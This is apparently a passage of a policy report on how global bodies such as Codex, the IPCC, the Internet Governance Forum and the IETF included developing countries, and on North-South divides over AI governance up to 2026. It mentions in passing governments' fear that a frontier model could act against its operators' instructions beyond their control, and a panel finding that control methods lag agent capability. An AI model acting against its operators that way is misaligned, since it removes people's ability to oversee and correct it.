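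Rich countries still attend more than poor ones. Boatwright and colleagues found that an average meeting of the labelling committee between 2016 and 2023 drew 61 countries, 29 of them high-income. Only three of the world's roughly 30 low-income countries attended. When the committee met online in 2021, attendance by most types of participant rose by about half, so travel costs were evidently still keeping people away. *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation* reports a similar pattern in the nutrition committee, where 71 per cent of members attended at least once between 2009 and 2019 and richer members took part more.

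Codex delegates do not always represent the public. At the labelling committee, 16 per cent of national delegates came from companies and their associations, and less than one per cent came from consumer and health groups. Costa Rica, Malaysia and Mozambique each sent only industry representatives. A government that cannot afford to send an official can let an exporter pay for the trip, and the exporter then helps to represent the country.

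Developing countries have nonetheless put their own subjects on the Codex agenda. Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay submitted an early paper on simple front-of-pack nutrition labels, and Costa Rica and New Zealand jointly led the drafting of the guidelines on them. Paraguay started work on a sweetener made from stevia, a plant native to the region. In a 2023 survey of members, more than 80 per cent of the 131 that replied said they were satisfied with Codex texts, and 82 of the replies came from low- and middle-income countries (Food Safety Magazine, *Codex members express satisfaction with Codex texts, barriers to implementation in latest survey*). The officials who answer such surveys mostly run Codex work at home, so they are likely to think well of it.

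### A majority of two

Codex adopts dozens of standards a year by consensus. But on 5 July 2012 it adopted limits for one drug by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*.

The drug was ractopamine, which farmers add to feed to make pigs and cattle leaner. The experts who advise Codex had assessed it several times and found the proposed residue levels safe. The EU's food safety agency thought there was too little data to settle whether they were safe, and many European consumers disliked the drug because of animal welfare concerns. Meat exporters wanted a Codex limit because, as Food Safety News' *Codex votes 69-67 to advance ractopamine limits for beef and pork* explains, it would make bans on treated meat easier to challenge at the WTO.

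A group of 11 Codex members, including Brazil, China, Ghana, South Africa, Tunisia, the EU and the United States, had met several times to seek a compromise (official account reproduced in University of Reading, 2011). In 2011 the United States asked for a vote, but members voted 68 to 59 against holding one, according to Alemanno and Capodieci (2012), in *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*.

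A year later Ghana made the request, and the EU asked for a secret ballot. Members agreed to the ballot by 92 to 41, voted 68 to 64 to proceed, and then approved the limits. The American delegation welcomed the result in USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), but added that voting "should be a rare exception" to consensus.

The Codex vote on ractopamine divided both North and South. Supporters included the United States, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ghana and the Philippines, according to The Cattle Site's *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Residue Levels for Beef* (2012). eFeedLink's *EU against international limit on ractopamine* (2012) lists the EU, China, Russia and India among the drug's opponents. The ballot was secret, so nobody can reconstruct the full division, but even if all 27 EU states voted against, 40 other members must have done the same. Countries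 divided by whether they exported meat from treated animals and by how their consumers felt about it.

That October the EU's farm ministers kept their ban. In conclusions reproduced by 3tres3 (2012), they said that adopting standards by a slim majority "undermines the credibility and universal acceptance" of those standards. But Taiwan, which had been under American pressure for years, announced in August that it would allow residues in beef.

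The ministers had a precedent from 1995, when Codex approved limits for several growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29. The United States and Canada then won a WTO case against Europe's ban on hormone-treated meat, but the EU kept the ban and put up with retaliatory tariffs. A narrow vote at Codex can give a government grounds for a WTO case, but it cannot force a large importer to change its rules. A small exporter or importer would find it much harder to withstand such tariffs.

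Codex kept working despite this. The session that voted on ractopamine also adopted more than 270 pesticide limits. In 2023 the commission again used a vote to approve limits for a similar drug, zilpaterol, over European opposition. Members seem to accept losing an occasional vote because they need Codex's other standards.

### The climate panel

In 1988, governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) through two UN agencies to assess climate research. Most of its early authors came from rich countries, and many developing countries doubted that it would treat them fairly. In December 1990, the UN General Assembly created a new committee, open to every state, to negotiate a climate treaty. The panel kept the scientific work and took steps to include more people from the South.

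Each of the IPCC's three working groups has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. In 2023 members elected pairs from France and China, the Netherlands and Singapore, and the United States and Malaysia. As in ISO's committees, "developing" covers some wealthy places. The richer country's government usually pays for most of the office that supports the group, so the co-chairs have equal rank but often unequal staff.

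Governments contribute voluntarily to a trust fund, which pays for authors from developing countries to travel to meetings and for one delegate from each eligible government to attend the main sessions. The panel does not pay authors a salary. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the panel's elected scientists choose among the nominees, taking regional balance into account.

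The share of the climate panel's authors who come from developing countries and former communist countries rose from 37 per cent in the fifth round of reports, finished in 2014, to 44 per cent in the sixth and 51 per cent in the seventh, which is now under way. Unlike SC 42, the panel publishes who its authors are and where they work. Esteve Corbera and colleagues looked beyond nationality in 2016 and found that many people who wrote the report on cutting emissions had trained at a small number of American and British institutions.

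The panel's most unusual feature is how it approves its reports. Scientists write the long chapters, which governments accept as a whole. Governments then approve the short summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors in the room. Delegates can ask for clearer or better balanced sentences, but the authors can refuse any change that contradicts the chapters. The panel decides by consensus, and a government that still disagrees can have its objection recorded.

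Southern governments have used this procedure to good effect. A chapter drafted for the 1995 report put a much lower money value on a death in a poor country than on one in a rich country, because economists had based the figures on what people could pay to avoid risk. India and other developing countries objected, and the summary included reservations about the method. The chapter stayed in the report, but no government had to endorse it.

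The same procedure can remove useful information. In Berlin in 2014, governments cut graphs that grouped countries by income from the summary on reducing emissions. Several large developing countries feared that negotiators would use the groups to assign them new duties. David Victor, who helped write the report, and two colleagues protested in *Science* that readers had lost an important finding. Navroz Dubash and two other report authors replied that any way of grouping countries has political consequences, so governments had reason to question the choice.

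Approval also favours delegations that can stay until the end. The March 2023 session in Interlaken on the final report of the sixth round ran two days over, and some delegates from developing countries had to leave before it finished. Since 2024 governments have disagreed repeatedly over the timetable for the seventh round. Several developing countries argue that a faster schedule would leave their scientists too little time to publish research that the panel could assess.

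That argument points to a limit that co-chairs and travel money cannot remove, because the panel assesses published work and institutes in rich countries produce most of it. Tejal Kanitkar and colleagues in India examined more than 500 future emissions scenarios from the sixth round and found that wide income gaps between rich and poor regions lasted until at least mid-century. The modellers had built those gaps into the scenarios before any author or government from the South saw the results.

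Governments nonetheless use the panel's work heavily. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015 they calculate their national emissions with its methods, which is much like following a technical standard. No large state had withdrawn from the panel until January 2026, when an American withdrawal order included it. That order came from a government that rejects climate policy as a whole, so it is weak evidence against the panel's design.

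### Tunis and a forum without decisions

Tunisia, whose information minister had led the campaign at UNESCO in the 1970s, proposed a world summit on the information society to the ITU in 1998. The summit met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Many developing countries wanted money for networks, and some, including China, Brazil and Iran, wanted governments to share control of the internet's system of names and addresses. A Californian non-profit called ICANN ran that system under a contract with the US government.

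Governments settled neither question at Geneva. Senegal's proposal for a "digital solidarity fund" led to a small voluntary fund that, like UNESCO's communication programme, had early appeal but little money. It closed within a few years. Governments also asked the UN secretary-general to appoint a working group on control of the internet. Its 40 members, drawn from governments, companies and civil society, reported in July 2005. They described four models of oversight because they could not agree on one, but they all supported a new forum for discussion.

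That autumn the EU, to Washington's surprise, also proposed a larger role for governments. The United States refused to give up its contract, and the delegates reached a deal only on the eve of the Tunis meeting. In the final text, governments recognised that they should all have an equal role and responsibility in international internet governance, as Brazil and China had wanted in principle. They also agreed that no country should interfere in decisions about another country's national domain, such as Brazil's .br. ICANN and the American contract stayed as they were. Governments would begin a process of "enhanced cooperation", which they did not define, and the UN would convene an Internet Governance Forum with no power to make decisions or oversee existing bodies.

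Both sides could accept this because each could interpret it differently. The United States had kept the existing system, and its critics had a text that described the matter as unsettled. The critics later pushed for further changes, notably in Dubai in 2012. Two UN working groups on enhanced cooperation ended without agreed recommendations, the second in 2018.

The forum has met every year since 2006, and anyone can attend. Governments, companies, engineers and campaigners speak alongside one another, and the UN appoints an advisory group from all of them to plan the programme. More than half of its meetings have been in developing countries, including Brazil, India, Kenya and Ethiopia, whereas SC 42 has mostly met in rich ones. Donations pay for its secretariat, and host governments cover much of the cost of the meetings. More than 150 countries and regions have started their own forums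 on the same model.

Critics have complained from the start that the forum changes little. In *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, WSIS Offers Critical Lessons*, Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) accept that the wider summit process has produced few tangible outcomes and no effective way to close digital divides. They still credit it with avoiding a treaty, leaving standards to existing bodies and including non-governmental groups in the discussions. Two of them work for the Global Network Initiative, whose members include large technology companies that had much to lose from a treaty.

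The largest change in control of the internet since Tunis came from outside the forum. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed how widely the United States spied on internet traffic. The next year the US government announced that it would give up its contract with ICANN, but refused to accept control by governments alone. In October 2016 it handed oversight to a group of companies, engineers, users and governments. The forum had kept the subject under discussion for eight years, but it is hard to show that it changed the American position.

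In December 2025 the UN General Assembly reviewed the summit's results after 20 years. Its president, Annalena Baerbock, called the shared vision of an inclusive information society "unfinished", since about a third of the world's people were still offline, according to Global Issues' *At UN, nations pledge people-first digital future, tighter AI safeguards*. Members made the forum permanent, so its mandate no longer needs renewing every five or ten years, but they did not give it power to make decisions. They also called for a stronger secretariat, more work between the annual meetings and a separate track for governments, Pielemeier and colleagues report. The track could persuade more ministers to come, or it could move the important discussions away from everyone else.

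### Engineers without delegations

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has written most of the internet's basic technical rules since 1986, including those for carrying data between networks and encrypting connections to websites. It has no members or national seats. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, read every draft and comment for free. Participants speak as individuals even when an employer pays for their time.

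Chairs of IETF working groups look for "rough consensus" instead of holding votes. They sometimes gauge opinion by asking people in the room to hum for or against a proposal. In a 2014 guide for the IETF, the engineer Pete Resnick explained that a group must consider every technical objection but need not accept it. A hundred people who repeat an objection the group has already answered do not outweigh five who have a sound reason to go ahead. Chairs must confirm decisions on the mailing list, so people who missed the meeting can still object.

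The IETF also limits any one company's influence over who leads it. A committee of volunteers chooses the leaders, and the organisers draw its ten voting members by lot from people who have taken part recently. No more than two may come from the same employer, so a company cannot fill the committee with its own staff, although one that sends many people still has a better chance of having some of them drawn.

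The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has standards in almost every computer and phone, and, unlike ISO, it publishes them free. But most of the people who write them come from rich countries. Stephen McQuistin and colleagues found in a 2021 study that North America's share of IETF document authors fell from about three-quarters in 2001 to under half in 2020. Europe accounted for most of the difference, and Asia's share also grew. Few authors came from Africa or Latin America.

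The IETF's in-person meetings draw 1,000 people or more and rotate between North America, Europe and Asia. It has met once in South America, in Buenos Aires in 2016, and never in Africa. People can take part online, and those who cannot afford the fee can ask for a waiver. The Internet Society, which helps to fund the IETF, has paid for some engineers and officials from developing countries to attend. A Kenyan engineer therefore faces fewer formal barriers at the IETF than at ISO, but still needs an employer willing to allow time for the work.

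What the engineers built depended partly on who took part. Internet domain names at first allowed only unaccented Latin letters, digits and hyphens, so a user in Cairo or Beijing had to type a foreign script to reach a local site. Engineers from China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan worked on the problem together, and in 2003 the IETF published a standard for names in other scripts. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not get national domains in Arabic until 2010, partly because ICANN had to settle its rules first.

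Governments dislike having no special standing in the IETF, but few have managed to move its work elsewhere. ITU study groups declined the new internet protocol that Huawei and its partners brought to them. Some governments take part in the IETF through their own engineers, including some who work for intelligence agencies, but these engineers have to win the argument like everyone else. The IETF therefore does worse on participation, at least for countries without a pool of network engineers, but better on openness, because anyone can read the whole record of a dispute.

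### The cases side by side

The table compares these bodies with the earlier episodes at UNESCO, the ITU and ISO. "Exits" include refusals to sign or to apply a result.

| Case | Who takes part | How it decides | Money for poorer members | Uptake | Exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's information order | Governments | Consensus, with a Southern majority in reserve | Small voluntary fund for projects | Very little; UNESCO dropped it in 1989 | United States, Britain and Singapore left UNESCO |
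| ITU satellite plan, 1988 | Governments | Negotiated treaty | None to build satellites | Still in force; few countries use their positions | None |
| ITU treaty, Dubai 2012 | Governments | Consensus, then a vote on the last night | Some travel grants | Two treaties at once, with little practical effect | 55 of 144 eligible delegations did not sign |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | National bodies and their experts | Consensus, then ballots | Some ISO training and travel support | Growing, mainly in the North | None known, but many poor countries never joined |
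| ISO 26000 | Six stakeholder groups in national delegations | Consensus, then ballots | Donations for travel | Hard to measure; no certificates | Five votes against; two campaign groups walked out |
| Codex | Governments, often with industry | Consensus, rarely a majority vote | Trust fund from 2004 | High, through trade rules and national law | EU kept its ban on ractopamine |
| Climate panel | Scientists and governments | Consensus, line by line for summaries | Trust fund for authors and delegates | High; the Paris Agreement relies on its methods | United States ordered to leave in 2026 |
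| Internet Governance Forum | Anyone | It does not decide | Donations, some for travel | Nothing to adopt; many local forums | None |
| Internet Engineering Task Force | Any individual | Rough consensus | Fellowships from the Internet Society | Almost universal | Attempts to move work to the ITU |

When both North and South accepted a result, no large minority had been outvoted on the issue it cared about most. The satellite plan, ISO 26000, the Tunis text and the climate summaries were all negotiated until most objectors could accept the wording. ISO 26000 did go to a ballot, but by then only five members opposed it. In Dubai and over ractopamine, a majority outvoted the other side on what that side considered a matter of principle, and the losers then ignored the result.

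The accepted bargains also left powerful countries with most of what they already had. The satellite plan used frequencies that hardly anybody wanted, Washington kept its contract at Tunis, and companies could follow ISO 26000 without an audit. In return, each bargain gave the South something definite: a reserved position in orbit, a recognised claim to equality, or half of the leading posts. These gains were worth more than the promises of aid at UNESCO because they did not depend on annual donations.

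Most of the accepted cases included travel money, though usually in small amounts. It allowed people from the South to attend meetings of Codex and the climate panel, but did not give them the data, models or staff to shape a text before the meeting. Similarly, a co-chair from the South can decide who speaks and which objection needs more time, but cannot supply research that nobody has paid for.

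North and South found it harder to agree on binding rules. Members of the Internet Governance Forum have had little reason to leave, since it cannot oblige them to do anything, and ISO 26000 won broad support after its drafters ruled out certification and tried to keep it out of trade law. Codex is the main exception, since its standards matter in trade disputes and almost every country remains a member. Most of its subjects are narrow, such as the amount of one pesticide on one crop, and its members share an interest in selling food abroad.

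### Did the designs cause the acceptance?

The nine cases cannot show which design feature mattered, because they differ in subject, period and membership as well as in rules, and several features occurred together. Researchers also tend to study bodies known for success or failure and overlook the many committees in which poorer countries took no interest.

Uptake can also be a misleading sign of acceptance, as with ISO 14001. Almost everyone uses the IETF's standards, even though few people from Africa have written any, because a computer that ignores them cannot communicate with the rest of the internet. Uptake is better evidence for the climate panel, because a government could dispute its findings with few immediate consequences, and most have not.

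Trust and money can also reinforce each other. Donors pay into funds for bodies they already value, and governments send good people to meetings they already think worthwhile. A body's large fund and high attendance may therefore both result from its reputation.

Comparisons within a single body are more informative, because the members, the subject and most of the rules stay the same. Some Latin American countries attended Codex meetings less often after their grants ended, and attendance at its labelling committee rose when a meeting moved online. Together these are fairly strong evidence that cost keeps countries away. The evidence that attendance changes the final text is much weaker. Nobody has checked whether the texts Codex adopted after the fund began were closer than earlier texts to the positions of the countries it supported.

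The effect of voting is harder to judge. Codex and the ITU reach most decisions by consensus, and the few contested votes were followed by lasting refusals to accept the result. But members call a vote when they have already failed to agree, so the vote and the refusal may both come from the same disagreement. The EU would almost certainly have kept its ban on ractopamine if Codex had never voted. The vote did, however, let the EU argue that the standard itself lacked authority, which it could hardly have done if it had let the text pass without objecting.

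A trust fund could test its effect cheaply. The Codex fund had to ration its money, and it funded the same number of meetings for every country in an income group. If it had randomly chosen some countries in each group to receive funding for extra meetings, evaluators could have compared how many comments the drafters accepted from those countries and from the rest of the group. No body in the table seems to have tried this.

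## What do governments mean by safe and responsible AI?

Governments negotiating about AI put "safe", "responsible", "trustworthy" and "ethical" into the same resolutions but mean different things by them. In the Codex dispute over ractopamine, by contrast, members disagreed about whether a given residue in pork was safe to eat, but they all knew what a residue was and roughly what harm it might do.

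Some governments mean preventing severe harm from the most capable systems, known as frontier models. They fear that such a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or that it could act against its operators' instructions in ways they cannot stop. These governments mostly propose tests before release and limits on what developers may build.

Others mean respect for people's rights. They worry about bank software that refuses loans to people from certain districts, camera networks that track protesters, and welfare systems whose decisions no official will explain. "Responsible AI" usually has this meaning, and the common remedies are impact assessments, human oversight and a way to appeal.

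Many developing countries also claim that AI is neither safe nor fair for a country that cannot get, run or change it. A health ministry that rents a foreign model may lose access if the supplier or the supplier's government withdraws it. A model trained mainly on English may give bad advice in Hausa. According to IT-Online, African ministers at a forum in Cape Town backed shared computing centres, models in local languages and training in AI skills to keep more of the economic gains in Africa.

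A government can want all three, and many do. But a small ministry may have only one or two officials for the whole subject, so it matters which one they work on.

### Four texts compared

UNESCO's 193 members adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021, when the United States was not a member. It is mainly about rights. Human rights and dignity come first among its four values, and its ten principles include fairness, privacy, human oversight and accountability. The members agreed that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or for "social scoring", which means rating citizens by their behaviour. China accepted that wording although it has vast camera networks of its own. Safety is one of the ten principles, but the drafters, who finished a year before ChatGPT appeared, gave little attention to models that their operators might be unable to control.

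The members also wrote that the most technologically advanced countries owe solidarity to the least advanced, and that wider access to AI should contribute to "a fairer world order with regard to information, communication, culture" and several other fields. This wording is close to what the South asked for at Belgrade in 1980, though it now took up part of one paragraph in a long text on ethics.

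In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States had drafted. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 120 other states backed it and that it passed without a vote. The resolution covers "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI outside the military field, and defines such systems as, among other things, reliable, explainable, respectful of human rights and oriented towards sustainable development. GZERO Media's *The UN's AI resolution* reports that members also promised not to use systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law.

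The Americans thus used the language of safety to describe something close to UNESCO's idea of responsibility. They did not single out frontier models, although those models had prompted an international summit at Bletchley Park in England less than five months earlier.

China sponsored the next resolution, which the General Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024 with American support. It concerns capacity-building, meaning help with skills, infrastructure and institutions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* describes it as urging wealthy countries to close the gap with poorer ones. The draft, UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), lists Algeria, Egypt, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda among its early co-sponsors. More than 140 countries had joined as co-sponsors by the time it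 was adopted.

The Chinese text also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The clause looks like a complaint about US restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. American diplomats could accept it because the resolution does not require any country to sell anything.

India held an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Its declaration was endorsed by 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations. The signatories called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI but mostly emphasised sharing its benefits, through voluntary projects on computing resources, skills and uses in science and public services. At the summit, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States totally rejected the global governance of AI. The United States could still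 sign the declaration because it imposed no rules.

| Text | Who accepted it | What it puts first | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | 193 members, without the United States | Human rights and dignity | Governments report on what they have done |
| US-led resolution, March 2024 | General Assembly, without a vote | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that respects human rights | None |
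| China-led resolution, July 2024 | General Assembly, without a vote | Help for developing countries | None |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations | Shared access and benefits | None; voluntary projects |

Rich and poor countries have accepted all four texts, which makes AI look less divisive than news was in the 1970s. But each sponsor put its own concern in the title and included other countries' concerns further down. None of the texts specifies what a developer must do before releasing a model, so governments have so far been able to sign without choosing between the three meanings.

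### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The summit series that led to New Delhi began with a focus on severe harm. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories included China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, so the concern has never been limited to the North.

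France renamed the event the AI Action Summit when it hosted it in February 2025. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text did too little on national security and on how global governance would work. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. India then called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. Switzerland has chosen "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as the theme for the next one, in Geneva in June 2027.

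The change of name partly reflects the hosts. It also suggests that safety in the Bletchley sense brought in few countries beyond those that build frontier models or are close to countries that do. In September 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres, reported which countries had joined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's principles, the Bletchley declaration and a statement by G7 ministers. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries, most of them in the South, had joined none.

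Only G7 members could sign a G7 statement, so no more than seven countries could have joined every initiative. The number that joined none, 118, is more useful, though it leaves out the UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, which nearly all of those countries had adopted. They helped write that recommendation but were absent from the smaller groups where governments discussed frontier models.

### Six proposals for one resolution

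In November 2026 the ITU's members ran into these differences over Resolution 214, which sets out what the organisation does about AI. They had adopted it in Bucharest in 2022, after the United States and Canada supplied one draft and European governments another. The title of the European draft, CEPT's *Draft New Resolution [EUR-2]* (2022), presents AI as a support for telecommunications and for the UN's development goals. The adopted text, ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), opens by recalling those goals and an older ITU resolution on the digital divide.

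Members submitted six proposals to amend the resolution for the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha. The American proposal went furthest. According to CircleID, it would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout, deleted the references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics. The United States had co-sponsored the original resolution four years earlier.

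AFP's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that on 22 September Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the American government would from then on call AI "super intelligence", and that he hoped the world would do the same. Researchers usually keep that term for a hypothetical system that outperforms the best humans at almost everything. The ITU's work on AI mostly concerns tasks like predicting faults in mobile networks and judging the quality of a telephone line. The American wording would apply the term to systems like these, and to a program that filters noise from a call.

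The ban on governance work would have had larger effects. In March 2026 ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) counted more than 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or in progress, and over 100 other AI activities. Some of these are plainly about governance. The ITU runs a course in which officials draft five-year plans for governing AI in their own countries. The first session, in October 2025, drew people from 33 countries. The ITU also helps run the secretariats of two new UN bodies on AI, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and co-leads the UN agencies' joint group on AI with UNESCO. A strict reading of the American text would have ended much of this work. Developing countries make the most use of the training.

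There is a respectable case for a narrower ITU, since its expertise is in networks and other organisations already work on AI ethics. Convergencia Latina's *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator* (2026) reports that Arielle Roth, the official responsible for American telecommunications policy, promised in February to resist an expansion of the ITU's role while supporting Doreen Bogdan-Martin's re-election. Devex reported in 2024 that the Biden administration had also resisted a draft UN agreement that recognised the organisation's "central role" in AI governance. The attempt to forbid the work outright was new in 2026.

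Anthony Rutkowski, a former ITU official who analysed the submissions for CircleID, judged the African, Arab, European and Australian proposals, and a joint one from China, India and Viet Nam, to be modest. Their sponsors, however, wanted different things from the ITU. The African Telecommunications Union had named AI among 12 priorities for Doha, alongside related topics such as the UN development goals (ATU, 2026). Arab interest had centred on practical help. Egypt steered a resolution through the ITU's 2025 development conference in Baku that directs the development sector to give technical assistance on AI, especially to developing countries (MEA Tech Watch, *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*).

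Europeans hoped to find allies on AI, which *European Preparations for PP-26* (Mattsson and von der Emden, 2026) listed among the subjects on which Europe saw common ground with others. The Council of the EU wanted technical standards to follow "a human-centric and human rights-based approach", but within the ITU's existing mandate, so the EU shared a little of the US's caution about the organisation's reach. Australia had taken a similar position on rights in Geneva that July.

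The joint proposal from China, India and Viet Nam is the most surprising, because Chinese and Indian soldiers have fought on their disputed border this decade and Viet Nam contests China's claims at sea. All three governments closely direct large telecommunications industries and want the ITU to stay useful to countries still building up their own AI.

The wording that members adopted in Doha is not public, so it is not clear what became of each proposal. On AI, IT-Online lists the agreed priorities as standards, training for developing countries and the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies". That summary keeps the aid and the old name for the technology, but does not mention ethics, rights or governance. Closing announcements leave out a lot, so this is weak evidence that the United States won on those points, but it does show which parts of the subject every delegation was willing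 to publicize.

### The panel and the Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where the United States has one vote and no veto, agreed by consensus to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. On 12 February 2026 members voted 117 to two, with two abstentions, to approve the 40 experts whom Guterres had proposed for the panel. The United States and Paraguay voted against, according to Associated Press' *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026).

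American diplomats argued that the panel went beyond the UN's competence. Guterres, quoted by Associated Press, argued that independent science would let all states take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. Without independent advice, a government that lacks its own AI experts depends on what companies and richer governments choose to tell it.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for warning about severe risks, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, chair the panel together. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's preliminary report, which has findings that support each camp. The panel found that the length of software task that AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind.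 It also found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15 per cent, and all other countries about 10 per cent. The panel attributed the divide between countries to differences in their capacity to influence how AI develops, and did not consider access to finished products enough.

The two chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. This protects the panel from the sort of fight governments have over the climate panel's summaries. It also gives a small country a good description of its problem but no advice.

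The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia. All 193 UN member states could attend, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts the turnout at nearly 170 states and more than 4,200 participants. The organisers held separate plenaries on AI's opportunities, the divide between countries, "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and human rights with human oversight, so nobody had to trade these competing meanings off against one another.

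Preparations for the Dialogue produced the clearest evidence of how priorities differ. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first. Most other groups, including companies, academics and campaigners, put safety first. Self-selection probably explains some of the emphasis on safety, since campaigners who follow UN consultations on AI are likely to worry about its dangers already. The governments' ranking is harder to dismiss, because most UN members are developing countries and they usually ask the UN for help.

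Speakers in Geneva differed on whether to mention human rights. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China did not refer to human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Türkiye or Japan. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all mentioned human-centric AI grounded in international human rights law. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 that year, so it delivered both the joint statement, which left out human rights, and its own, which included them.

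Tanner and colleagues report that the United States sent a working-level delegation, which spoke about adoption, growth and liberty. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, lawyers writing for EJIL: Talk!, see little prospect of agreement on rights or basic principles of governance. They think the only theme that could yield commitments is universal access, together with the capacity to set conditions on it.

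### Two clubs

China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a place to cooperate on innovation, and the action plan that China published at the same conference covers computing, open ecosystems and security governance. Far more countries, at least 140, co-sponsored China's resolution in 2024. Joining an organisation led by one of the two AI powers is a bigger step than co-sponsoring a resolution, because it may annoy the other power.

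The United States is also recruiting partners through Pax Silica, an initiative it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. Ten partners joined at a summit in June 2026, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama, bringing the total to 24 signatories. At the same meeting, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The State Department has also announced grants of $1 million to $50 million from a fund linked to Pax Silica, beginning with a pilot project at Panama's ports.

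China offers members of its AI group cooperation and open models, and the United States offers members of its group investment and a place in its supply chain. Neither group requires its members to agree on what makes AI safe, so a government in the South can accept either offer without taking a position on frontier risk or on rights.

### September 2026

Khalilur Rahman, Bangladesh's foreign minister, counted 128 delegations that raised AI at the General Assembly's annual debate in September, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from governments other than China and the Western AI powers. Those from the South ranged from a demand for a treaty to a refusal to regulate.

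| Government | What its speaker wanted |
|---|---|
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI, soon |
| Barbados | Rules that "every State has had the opportunity to shape" |
| South Africa | A stake for Africa in the rules, and more processing of its minerals at home |
| DR Congo | Support for the Global Dialogue and a fund for capacity-building |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access |
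| India | The right of each nation to develop its own models and strategy |
| Pakistan | Slower frontier development, provided that nobody uses it to control access |
| Nigeria | Less fear and more use of AI in health, schools and farming |
| Argentina | No regulation in advance, and limited liability for companies that use AI agents |

The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, made the complaint about standards most directly when she told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive norms they had too little part in creating. Congo and South Africa both cited minerals in making their claim. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but most of it goes into batteries, and AI chips need little, so cobalt gives Congo less leverage over AI companies than its speakers implied.

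Northern governments asked for something different. On 21 September Finland and Norway called for controls on frontier models, with tests before deployment, independent evaluation, common standards and perhaps a new international institution. Norway said 22 leaders supported the call at its launch. Two days later, Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, responded to calls of this kind in the Security Council. He said he took the case for pacing seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

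### Is pacing a form of gatekeeping?

Dar's fear has some basis. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the American government up to 30 days with a new model before its release. The Treasury and two security agencies lead it. Officials in Islamabad or Abuja get no such early access and must trust the result. Governments can also block sales. Kerry, one of the Brookings authors, argued in July that the Trump administration's embargo on the latest models from Anthropic, an American AI company, had damaged its own hopes of exporting AI.

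The history of other technologies gives developing countries further reasons for suspicion. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states kept their weapons and the other signatories promised not to acquire any. In return, all were to have access to peaceful nuclear technology. India called the treaty discriminatory and never signed it. Many signatories have since complained that supplier countries' export controls held back the civil technology the treaty promised.

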